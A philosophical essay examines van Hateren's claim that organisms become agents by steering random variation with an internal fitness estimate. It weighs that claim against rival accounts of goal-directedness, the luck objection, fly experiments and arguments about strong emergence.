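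On McShea's view, these systems are all guided by a *field*, a larger physical structure that surrounds the thing it guides. Sea turtles find the beach where they hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. Dung beetles roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line by orienting to the Milky Way, and they became disoriented when researchers fitted them with shields that hid the sky. The beetle's nervous system is essential, but it cannot supply the direction by itself. Babcock and McShea hold that guidance always comes from outside the thing it guides, although a field that guides a cell can lie inside the body. This contradicts van Hateren's idea that a goal is genuine because the organism carries it inside.

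The ink seems to be goal-directed in the same minimal way as the ball. The temperature difference acts as a field, and the ink gathers in the cold again after someone stirs the tank. But only the cloud of ink as a whole shows this persistence. A single particle in the warm water is as likely to move away from the cold as towards it, and it just stays longer if it happens to get there. Braitenberg's cart is similar.

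The same is true of an organism with steered variability. Like the ten-state system, it stays longer in good states but does not return to them any faster.

The homeostat shows persistence and plasticity much more clearly. Ashby could reverse one of its connections, and the machine would search until it was stable again. But it is hard to identify a field that guided the search. The currents guide the needles once the connections work, but nothing inside or outside the machine indicates which of the 390,625 combinations will work. A field theorist must either deny that the search is goal-directed or accept that a system can be persistent and plastic without guidance.

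Simulated annealing has plasticity while its temperature is high, since it can reach a good solution from many starting points. It loses its persistence once it has cooled. If something then moves it to a poor solution, it may stay there, because the temperature does not rise again. In the homeostat, and in a bacterium with steered variability, being in a poor state restarts the random change.

*What does it mean to be an agent?* gives a version of this account that suits van Hateren better. It identifies the goal with the stable end state, so the system need not represent the goal or predict how to reach it. But under this version, the system should also compensate for disturbances by changing its own processes. Unlike the ink, the homeostat does this when it changes its connections.

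Some critics think the whole approach leaves out what matters about living things. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges field theory, which it describes as modeling organisms on artifacts and explaining their ends in terms that are not *normative*, meaning that they involve no standard by which things can go well or badly. The ink usually ends up in one place, but it doesn't fail at anything if it ends up elsewhere.

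### Goals that come from selection

Natural selection might supply the missing standard. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word *teleonomy* for end-directed processes in living things. Biologists had become so wary of purpose that they would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. Pittendrigh wanted to let them describe this end without implying that a future event had caused the journey. Ernst Mayr later restricted the term to processes controlled by a program, such as the information in DNA, and denied that evolution itself has a goal.

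Selection explains where such programs come from, and many philosophers have also used it to identify their goals. On this approach, a state is a mechanism's goal if selection favoured the mechanism because it led to that state.

The ink has no goal because it has no history of selection. Any goals that the thermostat, the cart, the homeostat and the annealing program have belong to the people who built or use them. Under Mayr's version, there is a stronger case that simulated annealing has a goal, because it is literally a program.

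The homeostat might also have a goal of its own under a proposal by the philosopher Justin Garson, which Van Hateren discusses. Garson extends the idea of selection to processes within one lifetime, such as those that act on the connections between nerve cells. The homeostat similarly discards connections that fail and keeps those that work. But it tries them one at a time, so no variants compete, and the process may not count as selection.

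On this account, a bacterium with steered variability has a goal if the steering evolved because it led to states of high fitness. But so does a bacterium with any other inherited routine that evolved for the same reason, such as swimming away from a toxin. The account doesn't require random change or an internal estimate for a goal, so it supports van Hateren's conclusion but not his reasons for it.

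### Knowing which way to go

*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) gives a more demanding account. It begins with a ball that rolls downhill and gets stuck in a hollow, where it would have to go uphill for a while to reach a deeper valley behind a ridge. A system could get out of the hollow by shaking itself at random, but Watson does not count that as goal-directed. A goal-directed system climbs in the particular direction that leads to lower ground later. It "knows which way to go", much as a child who turns down one marshmallow now to get two later has to know what waiting will bring.

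Suppose there is a ridge five steps away on either side, and the deeper valley lies behind the one on the right. A walker that knows the way reaches the right-hand ridge in five steps. If we ignore the slope, a walker that steps at random takes 25 steps on average to reach either ridge, and half the time it reaches the wrong one.

According to Watson, knowledge of this kind comes in degrees, and even a ball with momentum has a little of it. The momentum reflects the slope the ball has just rolled down and can carry it over a small ridge, which helps if the ground beyond is usually lower. But momentum records only one direction, and the ball loses that record when it turns round.

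A swimming *E. coli* is in a similar position, since it prolongs a run while conditions are improving. By Watson's standard, its swimming is more goal-directed than steered variability, which never favours a direction. Van Hateren's account instead locates agency in the random variation that starts when the organism has no information about what to do. The two accounts therefore differ on whether not knowing the right direction counts against having a goal.

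None of the five systems does well here. The ink and the cart have no information about direction. The thermostat acts in the right direction but never moves away from its target to reach it later. Simulated annealing goes uphill, but at random, and Watson contrasts such random movement with goal-directed behaviour. The homeostat also searches at random and keeps no record of which settings have failed.

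Steered variability may still score slightly above zero. Watson asks whether an internal state helps a system do better, and whether the improvement comes from information about the landscape rather than from random shaking. The changes in steered variability are random, but the organism changes more in some places than in others, and this difference reflects the landscape.

Random disturbances can also help a system learn a direction. Watson describes networks that settle into one imperfect solution after another, with random shocks in between. If the parts adjust their connections along the way, the network can learn from the solutions it has visited and later find better ones. A bacterium whose only response to doing well is to vary less has no such memory.

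This account also shows that a favoured state is far from being a goal. An internal state can change where a system ends up without making its behaviour better. Biologists usually define "better" by survival and reproduction, as van Hateren does. Watson instead asks whether the organisation of a system's parts lets them do more of what they already tend to do. A body can pass this test if its cells do better together than they would as a disorganised colony. Watson concedes that this only moves the question to the parts, since one still has to assume what they are supposed to do.

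The table applies the four accounts to the five systems and to a bacterium with steered variability.

| System | Steering by error | Persistence and plasticity | Past selection | Knowing which way to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | No: passive | Minimal, and only as a cloud | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Borrowed goal | Hardly: it makes no detours |
| Braitenberg's cart | Doubtful: no target | Weak | Borrowed goal | No |
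| Homeostat | Yes, though its search has no direction | Yes, but no field guides its search | Borrowed goal | No: it searches at random |
| Simulated annealing | Yes | Only until it cools | Borrowed goal | No: it climbs at random |
| Bacterium with steered variability | Only on a loose reading | Weak | Yes, if the steering evolved for this | Hardly |

### Information about the future without foresight

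Van Hateren argues that high fitness is not a real goal of ordinary Darwinian evolution, because evolution has no foresight. But the loop cannot foresee the results of its changes either. He replies that the organism has "as if" foresight, which rests on past selection and learning. He adds that this foresight is not real, because real foresight would conflict with causality.

A chess player uses foresight when she predicts her opponent's reply from what she already knows. It would be too strict to say that foresight requires future events to influence the present, which would conflict with causality. The player's knowledge comes from the past, as the bacterium's does, but unlike the bacterium she can compare one move with another.

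Van Hateren's population model shows roughly how much each kind of information helps. For an organism ten units from the best type, a low fitness estimate leads to larger steps, which raise the share of well-matched offspring from 0.6% to 24%. If the organism also knew the right direction and every step went that way, the share would double to 48%. With full foresight, it could choose only mutations that worked, and the share would be 100%.

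The estimate therefore favours a large change over a small one, but it does not favour one direction over its opposite. The organism has no foresight about a particular step, but it has some information about the future. *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* calls this "merely a probabilistic expectation". It also explains that the expectation is usually right because environments tend to change slowly, so offspring that resemble a successful parent will probably succeed too.

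Evolution does not always favour the greatest possible foresight. *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* describes simulated agents that differ in how well they can foresee the consequences of new behaviours. In some fluctuating environments, they evolved an intermediate ability rather than the greatest available, because each sudden reversal favoured the less accurate agents. The result depends on the assumption that even the best foresight cannot track the environment perfectly, but it suggests that an organism with little foresight is not necessarily poorly adapted.

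However, "as if" foresight cannot be what makes a goal genuine. Like the internal estimate of fitness, a mountain hare's white coat was shaped by past selection, and it grows as if the hare foresaw a snowy winter. Van Hateren regards the coat's purpose as merely apparent. The estimate is more flexible than the coat because it responds to present circumstances, but a cell's inherited routine for switching to another sugar also responds to them, and he classes that routine as automatic.

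### Whether carrying the goal inside makes it genuine

The main argument must therefore be that the organism has an internal goal. Van Hateren calls a high fitness estimate a true goal and high fitness only an "as if" goal, because only the estimate has its own effects inside the organism. Noble and Noble (2017) make a similar distinction in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* They accept that evolution may lack foresight, but argue that organisms can have internal short-term goals and can harness random change in response to challenges.

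Requiring a system to carry its goal inside it rules out the ink, since nothing in an ink particle registers how it is doing. It does not rule out the thermostat, which contains its set value, or the homeostat, which is even closer to van Hateren's loop. When a signal inside the homeostat registers that a needle has strayed, the connections change until one set works. Unlike van Hateren's loop, the homeostat does not make larger changes when things are worse, and Ashby fixed its list of random settings in advance. But an engineer could easily add graded changes and a source of fresh noise.

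For practical purposes, it may be reasonable to describe both the homeostat and the organism as having goals. Someone who knows that the homeostat tends to become stable can predict that it will recover from a reversed connection without tracing its wiring. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* distinguishes weak from strong teleology. In weak teleology, physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything, and talk of goals is a useful shorthand or source of hypotheses. In strong teleology, only a goal could explain what happens, and the paper places this kind outside biological explanation. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, likewise want experiments, rather than philosophical commitments about words, to settle whether a system has goals. But van Hateren thinks the organism's goal exists whether or not anyone finds it useful to mention.

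Van Hateren could reply that the homeostat's goal is really Ashby's. *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* says that automata in general follow their designer's goal and not their own. But van Hateren also holds that the swampman has the same functions as the person it duplicates. If origins don't matter there, it is hard to see why they should matter for machines. Lightning could in principle assemble a homeostat too, and its goal could not then be attributed to a designer.

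A better reply is that nothing is at stake for the homeostat. It is no worse off with its needles at the ends of their range, while a bacterium with a low estimate may be about to die. Barandiaran and Rama build on this kind of difference in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where they ground goals in how an autonomous system maintains itself rather than in past selection. Van Hateren does not think self-maintenance is enough, because it can be entirely automatic, but he could agree that a goal must matter to the system that has it.

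This separates the organism from Ashby's machine, but it also changes the argument. By van Hateren's original reasoning, a favoured state is a goal whatever the estimate represents, so the homeostat has a goal too. If a goal is genuine only when the estimate concerns the organism's own prospects, then favouring a state is not enough, and the argument depends on how the estimate relates to fitness.

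Even then, the gap is narrow. If a needle at the end of its range gradually burned out its unit, keeping the needles within bounds would prolong the machine's life, and the signal that triggers the switches would roughly track its chances of survival. The machine still could not reproduce, but neither can a mule, and van Hateren accepts that a mule's organs have their usual functions because the mule has a normal estimating process. A mule's expected reproduction is zero however healthy it is, so that process can at best track its survival, as the signal in the altered homeostat does. Van Hateren could point to the mule's fertile ancestors, but then history would matter after all.

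A more lasting difference is that organisms can revise their goals. Van Hateren notes that evolution and learning can both change how an organism's estimate works. The homeostat's bounds stay where Ashby set them, so the needle positions that count as good never change. If an animal learns what is good for it, being able to revise its goals is a strong reason to call them its own. The reason is weaker for a bacterium, whose estimate probably changes mainly over generations. In that case the lineage revises the goal, while the single cell in poisoned water has to rely on the estimate it inherited.

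## What chance and determination each contribute

According to the argument for agency, an organism with steered variability behaves in a way that is neither fixed in advance nor merely random. Van Hateren reasons that a chain of determinate causes only continues what was already under way, so nothing in it counts as a beginning. A chance event does begin something, but without a purpose. On this view, an organism that combines chance with determinate causes begins things for a purpose.

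David Hume denied that anything could lie between chance and necessity. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs disagrees in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), citing evolution, which combines random mutation with lawful selection. Both can be right, because a single event is either fixed by everything that came before it or not, as Hume thought, but a long process can contain events of both kinds.

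### Adding chance and multiplying by it

Suppose a machine receives a signal and a coin toss that counts as +1 or −1. If the machine adds them, a signal of 10 gives 9 or 11, and a signal of 2 gives 1 or 3. The signal sets the average, and chance scatters the results around it by the same amount whatever the signal. When the signal is large, we can ignore the coin and still predict the result closely.

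If the machine instead multiplies the signal by a random factor of +1 or −1, a signal of 10 gives +10 or −10, and a signal of 2 gives +2 or −2. The average output is zero whatever the signal, and we can't ignore either factor.

Van Hateren uses this contrast to distinguish his loop from an ordinary determinate system with added noise. In steered variability, the estimate sets the typical size of a change and so multiplies the random draw. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of them matters more, just as it makes little sense to ask whether a rectangle's area comes mainly from its length or its width.

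Still, in the example, the signal determines the size of the result and the coin determines its sign. When the random draw comes from a bell curve, chance affects the size as well. Multiplication is also too common to be a mark of agency. A radio's volume knob multiplies static by a determinate setting, and nobody thinks this makes the radio an agent.

### How one chance event affects the next

Unlike the radio, the organism has a feedback loop. In van Hateren's model of mutation, with 5,000 organisms and a steady environment, a parent five units from the best type has a fitness of 1.1 and a typical step of 3.0. If its offspring mutates by exactly that amount towards the best type, it ends up two units away, with a fitness of 1.7 and a typical step of 2.0. If it mutates by the same amount in the other direction, it ends up eight units away, with a fitness of 0.5 and a typical step of 5.9.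 The same random draw in the next generation then produces a change almost three times as large for the offspring that moved away as for the one that moved closer.

Each later draw depends on all the draws before it. Van Hateren points out that this breaks the common modelling assumption that noise is independent of the signal and of earlier noise. He describes chance and determination in such a loop as thoroughly entangled. But history affects only the size of each step, which is always equally likely to go either way.

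Lifeless things can show the same entanglement. How far an ink particle moves next depends on the temperature of the water around it, and earlier collisions with water molecules brought it to that spot. Entanglement is therefore not enough for agency, so van Hateren's claim must rest on the internal estimate of fitness.

### What a long record reveals

Van Hateren's test for steering in a line of descent uses a *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the recorded steps if the estimate set their typical sizes, divided by their probability if the size was fixed. If steering produced a step with typical size λᵢ, and the rival hypothesis assumes a fixed size λ₀, the expected logarithm of the ratio is

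$$\ln\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_i}-\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\lambda_i^2}{2\lambda_0^2}.$$

This is zero when the two sizes are equal and positive otherwise. The ratios for successive steps multiply, so the evidence accumulates.

Suppose a lineage has a typical step of 2 for three-quarters of its history and 4 for the rest. The fixed typical size that best fits this history is about 2.65. A step of 1, taken while the typical size is 2, favours steering by about 1.25 to 1. But steering will occasionally produce a step of 5 then too, which counts against it by nearly 3 to 1, so a single step can't settle the question. In the long run, each step multiplies the odds in favour of steering by about 1.11, so they reach roughly 200 to 1 after 50 steps and 40,000 to 1 after 100. Steps taken in bad conditions contribute more because their typical size differs more from the fixed one, which is why the evidence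 in van Hateren's simulations built up faster when fitness was low.

Odds of 40,000 to 1 show that a fixed step size explains the record very poorly, but the direction of the next step is as undetermined as it was at the start. It therefore doesn't follow that the trajectories gradually become "nearly completely determined" by the estimate, as Van Hateren concludes.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the two contributions. Recording the direction of a step takes one bit, the same as recording a fair coin toss. In the example, knowing the steering rule saves only about 0.15 bits per step compared with assuming the best fixed step size. Most of the detail of the path therefore comes from chance. The estimate mainly affects where the path spends its time.

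### The luck objection

If chance picks the step, the organism doesn't seem to be the one choosing it. Philosophers call this the *luck objection* and usually direct it at theories of human free will. The Information Philosopher's *Chance NOT the Direct Cause of Human Action* reports J. J. C. Smart's remark that he would feel less free if a quantum event in his brain could send him into the garden to eat a slug.

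The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the objection a more careful form. In his example, Jane has good reasons to go on holiday to Hawaii and good reasons to go to Colorado, and she chooses Hawaii. God then repeatedly returns the universe to its state a minute before her decision and lets it run again. If nothing determined her decision, she chooses Hawaii in some replays and Colorado in others, although everything about her beforehand is the same. Her choice in any one replay then looks like a matter of chance.

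Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, answers this and four other versions of the objection. Potter argues that Jane's two options have no fixed probabilities before she deliberates, because no brain could store a ready-made response to every situation. She has to work out how much each reason weighs while she is deciding. McCall and Lowe add that her decision is nothing like a coin toss, because she would have reasons for it in either replay.

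Neither reply works for the bacterium, because it has no reasons for one change rather than another, and in van Hateren's equations the estimate fixes the probabilities before each change. Each step is a random draw from a bell curve of known width.

A better reply for van Hateren is that the organism controls the long-run pattern of changes rather than any single change. In the ten-state system, the result of a single redraw is luck, but if we replay a long stretch many times, the system ends in the good state in 53% of the replays, compared with 10% for a system that redraws at the same rate in every state.

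A casino has this kind of control. It can't influence where a roulette ball lands, but on even-money bets at a wheel with one zero it wins 19 times in 37. After 10,000 equal bets, the chance that it is ahead is more than 99%. Its profit over that time comes from the odds, although the result of every spin is luck. Potter makes the related point that living things don't control every microscopic event, but control what happens closely enough to reach their goals and stay alive. Natural selection could not have favoured this control if its results were purely random.

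This reply works better for a lineage than for one cell with little time. Suppose a cell in the position of the ten-state system dies unless it finds the good state within 20 ticks. It has a 64% chance of survival with the fast redraws that a low estimate causes, compared with about 10% with slow redraws. Steering therefore explains why survival was likely, but only luck explains why some cells survived and the other 36% died, because they all steered equally well.

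The philosopher Alfred Mele suggests that an agent's earlier choices partly set the odds it faces now, so its present luck is partly its own doing. The bacterium's earlier changes also affect its present odds, but those changes also happened by chance.

*Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* argues that luck is still a formidable problem for anyone who thinks that free will requires indeterminism. According to Carstensen, either agents whose actions are undetermined have no free will, or some randomness is part of what free will is. Van Hateren can more easily accept some randomness, because he claims much less for the bacterium than free will, and the bacterium's moral responsibility is not at issue.

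### When chance only proposes

In two-stage models like William James's, chance only supplies the options, and a determinate process selects among them. For example, the idea of eating a slug may occur to someone by chance, but their reasons and character normally rule it out. Brembs calls the first stage "free" and the second "willed", and lists the biologist Martin Heisenberg and Bob Doyle among the models' recent defenders.

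Steered variability has no second stage, so the organism undergoes every change that chance produces. In the population model, at ten units from the best type, a steered mutation has a 24% chance of producing a well-matched organism. If the organism could draw five such mutations, compare them and keep the best, the chance would rise to 75%.

Two-stage models give the agent more control over individual actions, but only if it has the foresight to compare options before taking one. They therefore don't help show that an organism without foresight can act.

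Van Hateren combined the two ideas in a simulation of animals with advanced nervous systems. In this model, plans change about four times as fast as behaviour. The organism estimates the fitness each plan would bring and varies its plans more when the estimate is low, so promising plans last longer and influence its behaviour more. In another 100 contests, populations that steered their planning in this way did better than populations that varied their plans by a fixed amount.

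Mitchell's two-stage model gives chance a less specific role. *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, by Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, quotes a passage from his 2023 book in which random fluctuations push networks of nerve cells out of habitual patterns and into new ones. Aaron Schurger and colleagues object that a theory of this type has to explain why the noise belongs to the agent. Van Hateren's theory offers an answer, because in it the organism's own estimate of its fitness determines how large the noise is.

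Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, gives a similar answer for people. He argues that organisms have "adaptive access to unpredictability", meaning they can increase or reduce it as their situation requires. When people try to produce random sequences of numbers, the sequences are more predictable if they are also doing a demanding memory task. Being unpredictable in this task therefore takes effort, unlike the extra variability that appears when somebody stops trying to move precisely.

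#### Agency as a source of unpredictability

Froese and colleagues propose a different connection between agency and chance. They hold that if an organism's purposes affect its behaviour, its physiology must become less predictable whenever this happens, and that no physiological cause can fully account for the change. They call these unpredictable changes "irruptions", and say that other processes in the body then turn them into appropriate behaviour. *Irruption Theory*, an earlier statement of the idea, concludes that motivated activity is inherently unpredictable from its material basis.

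In van Hateren's account, the amount of randomness has an ordinary physiological cause, and steering can make an organism either more or less regular. An animal that is doing well should vary little, and steering produces this steadiness just as it produced the animal's greater variation when it was doing badly.

An experimenter could compare the two proposals by measuring the internal estimate of fitness. Van Hateren's proposal predicts that variability follows the estimate. The irruption theory predicts additional variability when an animal is striving for something, even after the experimenter has allowed for every physiological cause. This additional variability would be hard to interpret, because it could also come from damage or an unmeasured cause. Froese and colleagues describe their account of how purposes show up in entropy as speculative.

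### Flies in a white drum

Experiments on flies offer some support for the idea that animals start behaviour themselves. For *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued fruit flies to small hooks and let them fly on the spot for 30 minutes inside a plain white drum. A meter recorded the short bursts of force with which they tried to turn. Nothing in the drum changed, yet all 13 flies kept trying to turn.

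Very long gaps between the flies' attempts to turn were too common for the attempts to come from simple noise, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. Noise whose rate also varied at random reproduced the mixture of short and long gaps but not their order, so the time of a fly's next turn depended on more than its current rate of turning. The researchers also forecast the turning force better when they used nonlinear models, in which small differences can have disproportionately large effects.

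Maye and colleagues conclude that a largely deterministic but unstable process in the brain starts the flies' turns, amplifying tiny differences until the result is unpredictable. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* applied measures of complexity to the same experiment and also found little randomness in the flies' behaviour. Young zebrafish also turn in an ordered way. *Brain-wide mapping of neural activity controlling zebrafish exploratory locomotion* reports that in uniform surroundings they make several turns to one side before switching to the other.

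The flies' behaviour was neither a fixed response to their surroundings nor simple noise. That fits van Hateren's description of agency, but it isn't evidence for his mechanism, because the experiment did not test whether flies vary more when they are doing badly. In the zebrafish, history affects the direction of a turn, whereas steered variability leaves the direction to chance.

Self-started turns may also matter less outside a blank drum. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) found that a single feature of what a fly sees could explain 93% of its turning decisions in free flight.

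Brembs argues that animals evolved to be unpredictable because other animals exploit predictable ones. The tentacled snake startles a fish on one side, and the fish's escape reflex carries it into the snake's mouth. Cockroaches flee from a puff of air at widely varying angles, so a predator can't use the same trick on them. The risk of exploitation explains why an animal would benefit from variable behaviour even when it is doing well, whereas a rule that reduces variability with success does not.

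### Whether pseudo-random numbers would do

A computer's random number generator is normally a deterministic procedure. If it starts from the same number twice, it produces the same sequence twice, which is why programmers call its output *pseudo-random*. Van Hateren's simulated lines of descent drew their mutations from generators in a computer program. The comb simulation and the contests between populations calculated how offspring would spread over the possible types instead of drawing individual mutations, and used random numbers only for the environment. So none of the effects he demonstrated needs real indeterminacy.

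Van Hateren's papers differ on whether agency needs real randomness. In *Active causation*, he calls his models "agnostic" about the source of the randomness. He considers the objection that if the randomness is only apparent, the organism's freedom is only apparent too, and replies that the randomness is probably real. In the 2021 paper, he uses "random" to mean indeterminacy in the world, not an observer's ignorance. He needs this stronger sense for his argument that the accuracy of the estimate is a cause in its own right.

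Both papers cite a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry. If we did not know the position of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe, its gravity would make the motion of molecules here unpredictable within a tiny fraction of a second. This limits prediction but doesn't show that anything is undetermined, because the electron could have a definite position that fixes how the molecules move. Van Hateren partly allows for this in 2021, when he says that the indeterminacy is either real or indistinguishable from real.

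Potter defends a stronger claim, using an argument by the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin. A position with infinitely many exact decimal places would contain infinite information, and a finite region of space can't hold that much. The later decimals therefore have no definite values, and an unstable system such as a brain amplifies differences that small. If this is right, there is real indeterminacy throughout the living world. But the argument makes the disputable assumption that a limit on information is a limit on what exists, and some interpretations of quantum mechanics are fully deterministic.

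Two bacteria could differ only in what sets the direction of each change. Real chance sets it in one, and a good pseudo-random process unconnected to the cell's circumstances sets it in the other. Both cells are equally likely to escape from poisoned water, they spend the same share of their time in good states, and their records give equally strong evidence of steering. Only van Inwagen's replays would tell them apart, because the second cell would do the same thing every time.

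Compatibilists, who hold that free will is compatible with determinism, can say that this difference is irrelevant to agency. The second cell would have changed less if its estimate had been higher, and they count that dependence as the kind of control an agent needs. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a reply to Potter and Mitchell, argues that an open future does not make agents more responsible. It points out that even on their account, control emerges only where something constrains the indeterminacy. Hills likewise thinks the source of the noise matters less than what turns it up or down. Pseudo-random behaviour is enough to outwit any opponent who can't predict every deterministic future.

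Van Hateren thinks a chance event starts something new because nothing determined it, so he could accept the compatibilist answer about steering but not about beginnings. But according to the luck objection, these chance events are not the organism's own doing. The part of the process that most plausibly belongs to the organism is its control over how much it changes, and that control works equally well without real chance.

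The ten-state system works without even pseudo-random numbers. If it goes through its states in a fixed order, staying 20 ticks in the good state and 2 ticks in each of the others, it still spends 53% of its time in the good state and never takes more than 18 ticks to return to it. For a real organism, the benefits of randomness are practical. A cell that changes at random doesn't need to store a list of possible changes or keep track of which ones it has tried, and its enemies can't learn the order.

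## Whether the accuracy of the estimate is a cause in its own right

An organism with steered variability controls how much it changes, but its molecules carry out every step of that control. Sensor proteins bind chemicals, and enzymes repair damaged DNA or leave it as it is. A complete list of such events would seem to explain everything the cell does without mentioning the cell. Some people conclude that only the molecules are causes, in which case the organism can hardly be an agent.

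In 2021, van Hateren argued that such a list would omit the accuracy of the fitness estimate, which is itself a cause. If he is right, the organism has a causal power that the powers and interactions of its parts do not determine, which is strong emergence. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) contrasts this with weak emergence, where large-scale features can be reduced to the parts in principle but not in practice. A traffic jam is weakly emergent if nobody can work it out by hand from what each driver does, but a simulation of the drivers reproduces it. Van Hateren offers his system as proof that strong emergence is feasible, not as a description of any known organism.

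### From an estimate to a new cause

The core of the argument has six steps:

1. The estimate directly affects only the rate of random change, through ordinary chemistry such as the efficiency of DNA repair.
2. As a result, the organism spends more time in forms where the estimate is high, whatever the estimate tracks.
3. This raises the organism's later fitness only if the estimate matches its fitness.
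4. Altering the accuracy of the estimate therefore alters later fitness.
5. If altering one thing reliably alters another, the first is a cause of the second. So accuracy is a cause.
6. Accuracy has its effect only through a long series of random changes, whose outcomes nothing fixes in advance. So the parts do not fix its power, and accuracy is a strongly emergent cause.

Van Hateren illustrates the fourth step with a computer simulation that estimates the temperature at some place. A better program makes the estimate more accurate without making the place any warmer. The estimate can also become less accurate without any change to the program, if the climate changes and the program's assumptions no longer hold. Likewise, a mutation might improve a bacterium's estimate without immediately changing its fitness, and a new toxin might make the estimate less accurate without changing the process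 that produces it.

The analogy leaves out the slow effect on later fitness, because a forecast does not affect the weather. It would be closer if farmers used the forecast to decide when to sow, because its accuracy would then affect the harvest.

### Changing the accuracy

The fifth step relies on *interventionism*, an approach to causation that van Hateren takes from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second by some other route, would change the second. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not produce a storm, so the needle does not cause storms.

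We can apply this test to accuracy using the ten-state system. Suppose an organism is expected to have 2 offspring per lifetime in the good state and 0.5 in each of the other nine. It redraws its state slowly in states where its estimate is high, and ten times as often in the others.

| Where the estimate is high | Time in the good state | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| In the good state only | 53% | 1.29 |
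| In one bad state only | 5% | 0.58 |
| In the good state and one bad state | 36% | 1.04 |
| Nowhere | 10% | 0.65 |

Moving the high estimate from the good state to a bad one lowers the organism's average fitness from 1.29 to 0.58. Van Hateren argues that the estimating process alone is not the cause of this drop, even though it is all we changed, because accuracy depends on fitness as well as on the estimate. Average fitness also falls to 0.58 if we leave the organism alone and change its surroundings so that a different state becomes the good one. If we make both changes so that the high estimate matches the new good state, average fitness stays at 1.29. The result therefore depends on whether the high estimate and the high fitness coincide.

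Van Hateren also considers other theories of causation. Accuracy counts as a cause under theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened, or as something that a mechanism connects to the effect. Other theories require a cause to transfer something, such as energy, to its effect, and he concedes that it isn't clear what accuracy would transfer.

### A cause or a statistic

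If the organism spends a share πᵢ of its time in state i, where its fitness is fᵢ, and there are N states, its average fitness is

$$\bar f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i + N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, f).$$

The first term is the plain average over the states, which is 0.65 here. The second depends on the *covariance*, which is positive if the organism spends extra time in states of high fitness. This term is +0.64 in the first row of the table, −0.07 in the second and zero in the last.

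Everything that steering adds to fitness is in the second term, the covariance, which supports van Hateren. But the covariance is a statistic we calculate from time shares and fitnesses, and nothing in the organism responds to it. The rate of random change responds only to the estimate. If a new toxin makes a cell's estimate useless, the cell's rate of change still depends on that estimate.

Many ordinary things work the same way. A key opens a door only if it fits the lock. Filing the key or replacing the lock can spoil the fit, but if a locksmith changes both so that they still match, the door still opens. The fit is therefore a cause by the interventionist test. But the shapes of the key and the lock determine whether they fit, and we don't credit the fit with any causal power beyond that of the shapes.

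Van Hateren accepts that the estimate's accuracy is at first only a degree of fit. He argues that accuracy gains causal power because the estimate controls random change, and that this power acts much more slowly than the estimating does. But a key's fit also makes no difference until somebody turns the key, and that doesn't seem to make the fit a cause in its own right.

He also argues that accuracy is not a material cause, because a relation between two values is not an event or process with a location. That reason seems insufficient. A balance tips because one pan is heavier than the other, which is also a relation between two values, and the tipping has ordinary physical causes.

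An estimate's accuracy depends on both the estimate and the actual fitness, so nobody can change it without changing the organism or its surroundings. That alone doesn't prevent accuracy from being a cause. Nobody can change the temperature of a block of ice without changing how its molecules move, and we still say that warming the ice melts it. We can treat temperature as a cause partly because it makes little difference how we warm the ice.

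If accuracy means how often or how closely an estimate is right, two equally accurate estimates can have quite different effects on average fitness. The estimates in the last two rows of the table are each wrong about one state in ten, and by the same amount. Average fitness falls from 1.29 to 1.04 when the estimate overrates a bad state, and to 0.65 when it underrates the good state.

Van Hateren gives no formula for accuracy in the 2021 paper, so he could choose one that gives more weight to more harmful errors. But if we measure accuracy by its effect on later fitness, greater accuracy raises later fitness by definition. We can still make the looser claim that better estimates usually help.

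### What the randomness adds

A key's fit with a lock is an unproblematic kind of cause, and the accuracy of the estimate could be one too. The claim that accuracy has causal power beyond that of the parts therefore depends on the sixth step.

Van Hateren imagines rebuilding the organism and its surroundings from scratch. If the random changes have no prior cause, the rebuilt organism would undergo different ones, and the accuracy of its fitness estimate would have different effects. He concludes that the parts do not determine the effects of this accuracy. He calls replaying a record of the original changes "cheating", because it would make a random system deterministic.

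The rebuilt organism would have a different history, but it wouldn't necessarily have different powers. A rebuilt lump of uranium would decay at different moments but with the same half-life. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2006) allows for such cases in *Emergence*. He accepts that the underlying conditions might fix only the chance that an emergent property appears, and argues that this is still a form of dependence on them.

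In van Hateren's loop, the chances change with what has already happened, but the parts still determine them. Suppose we toss a fair coin and then a second coin, which lands heads 90% of the time if the first landed heads and 50% of the time if it landed tails. The chance of two heads is 45%, the chance of heads and then tails is 5%, and the other two sequences each have a 25% chance. The coins and the rule fix all four chances before the first toss, but not which sequence will occur.

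Van Hateren adds that the effect of the estimate's accuracy depends on future changes in the organism and its environment that are still undetermined. But a boat's course also depends on tomorrow's wind, and this gives the boat no causal power beyond those of its hull and sails.

Randomness is not necessary either. If the ten-state system goes through its states in a fixed order, every figure in the table stays the same. Accuracy therefore makes just as much difference in a deterministic system, where van Hateren agrees that any emergence may be only weak. An earlier paper, *Consciousness results when communication modifies the form of self-estimated fitness*, treated the individual fluctuations as the cause instead. That fits better with a theory in which chance is essential, but on that view the organism deserves less credit for the result.

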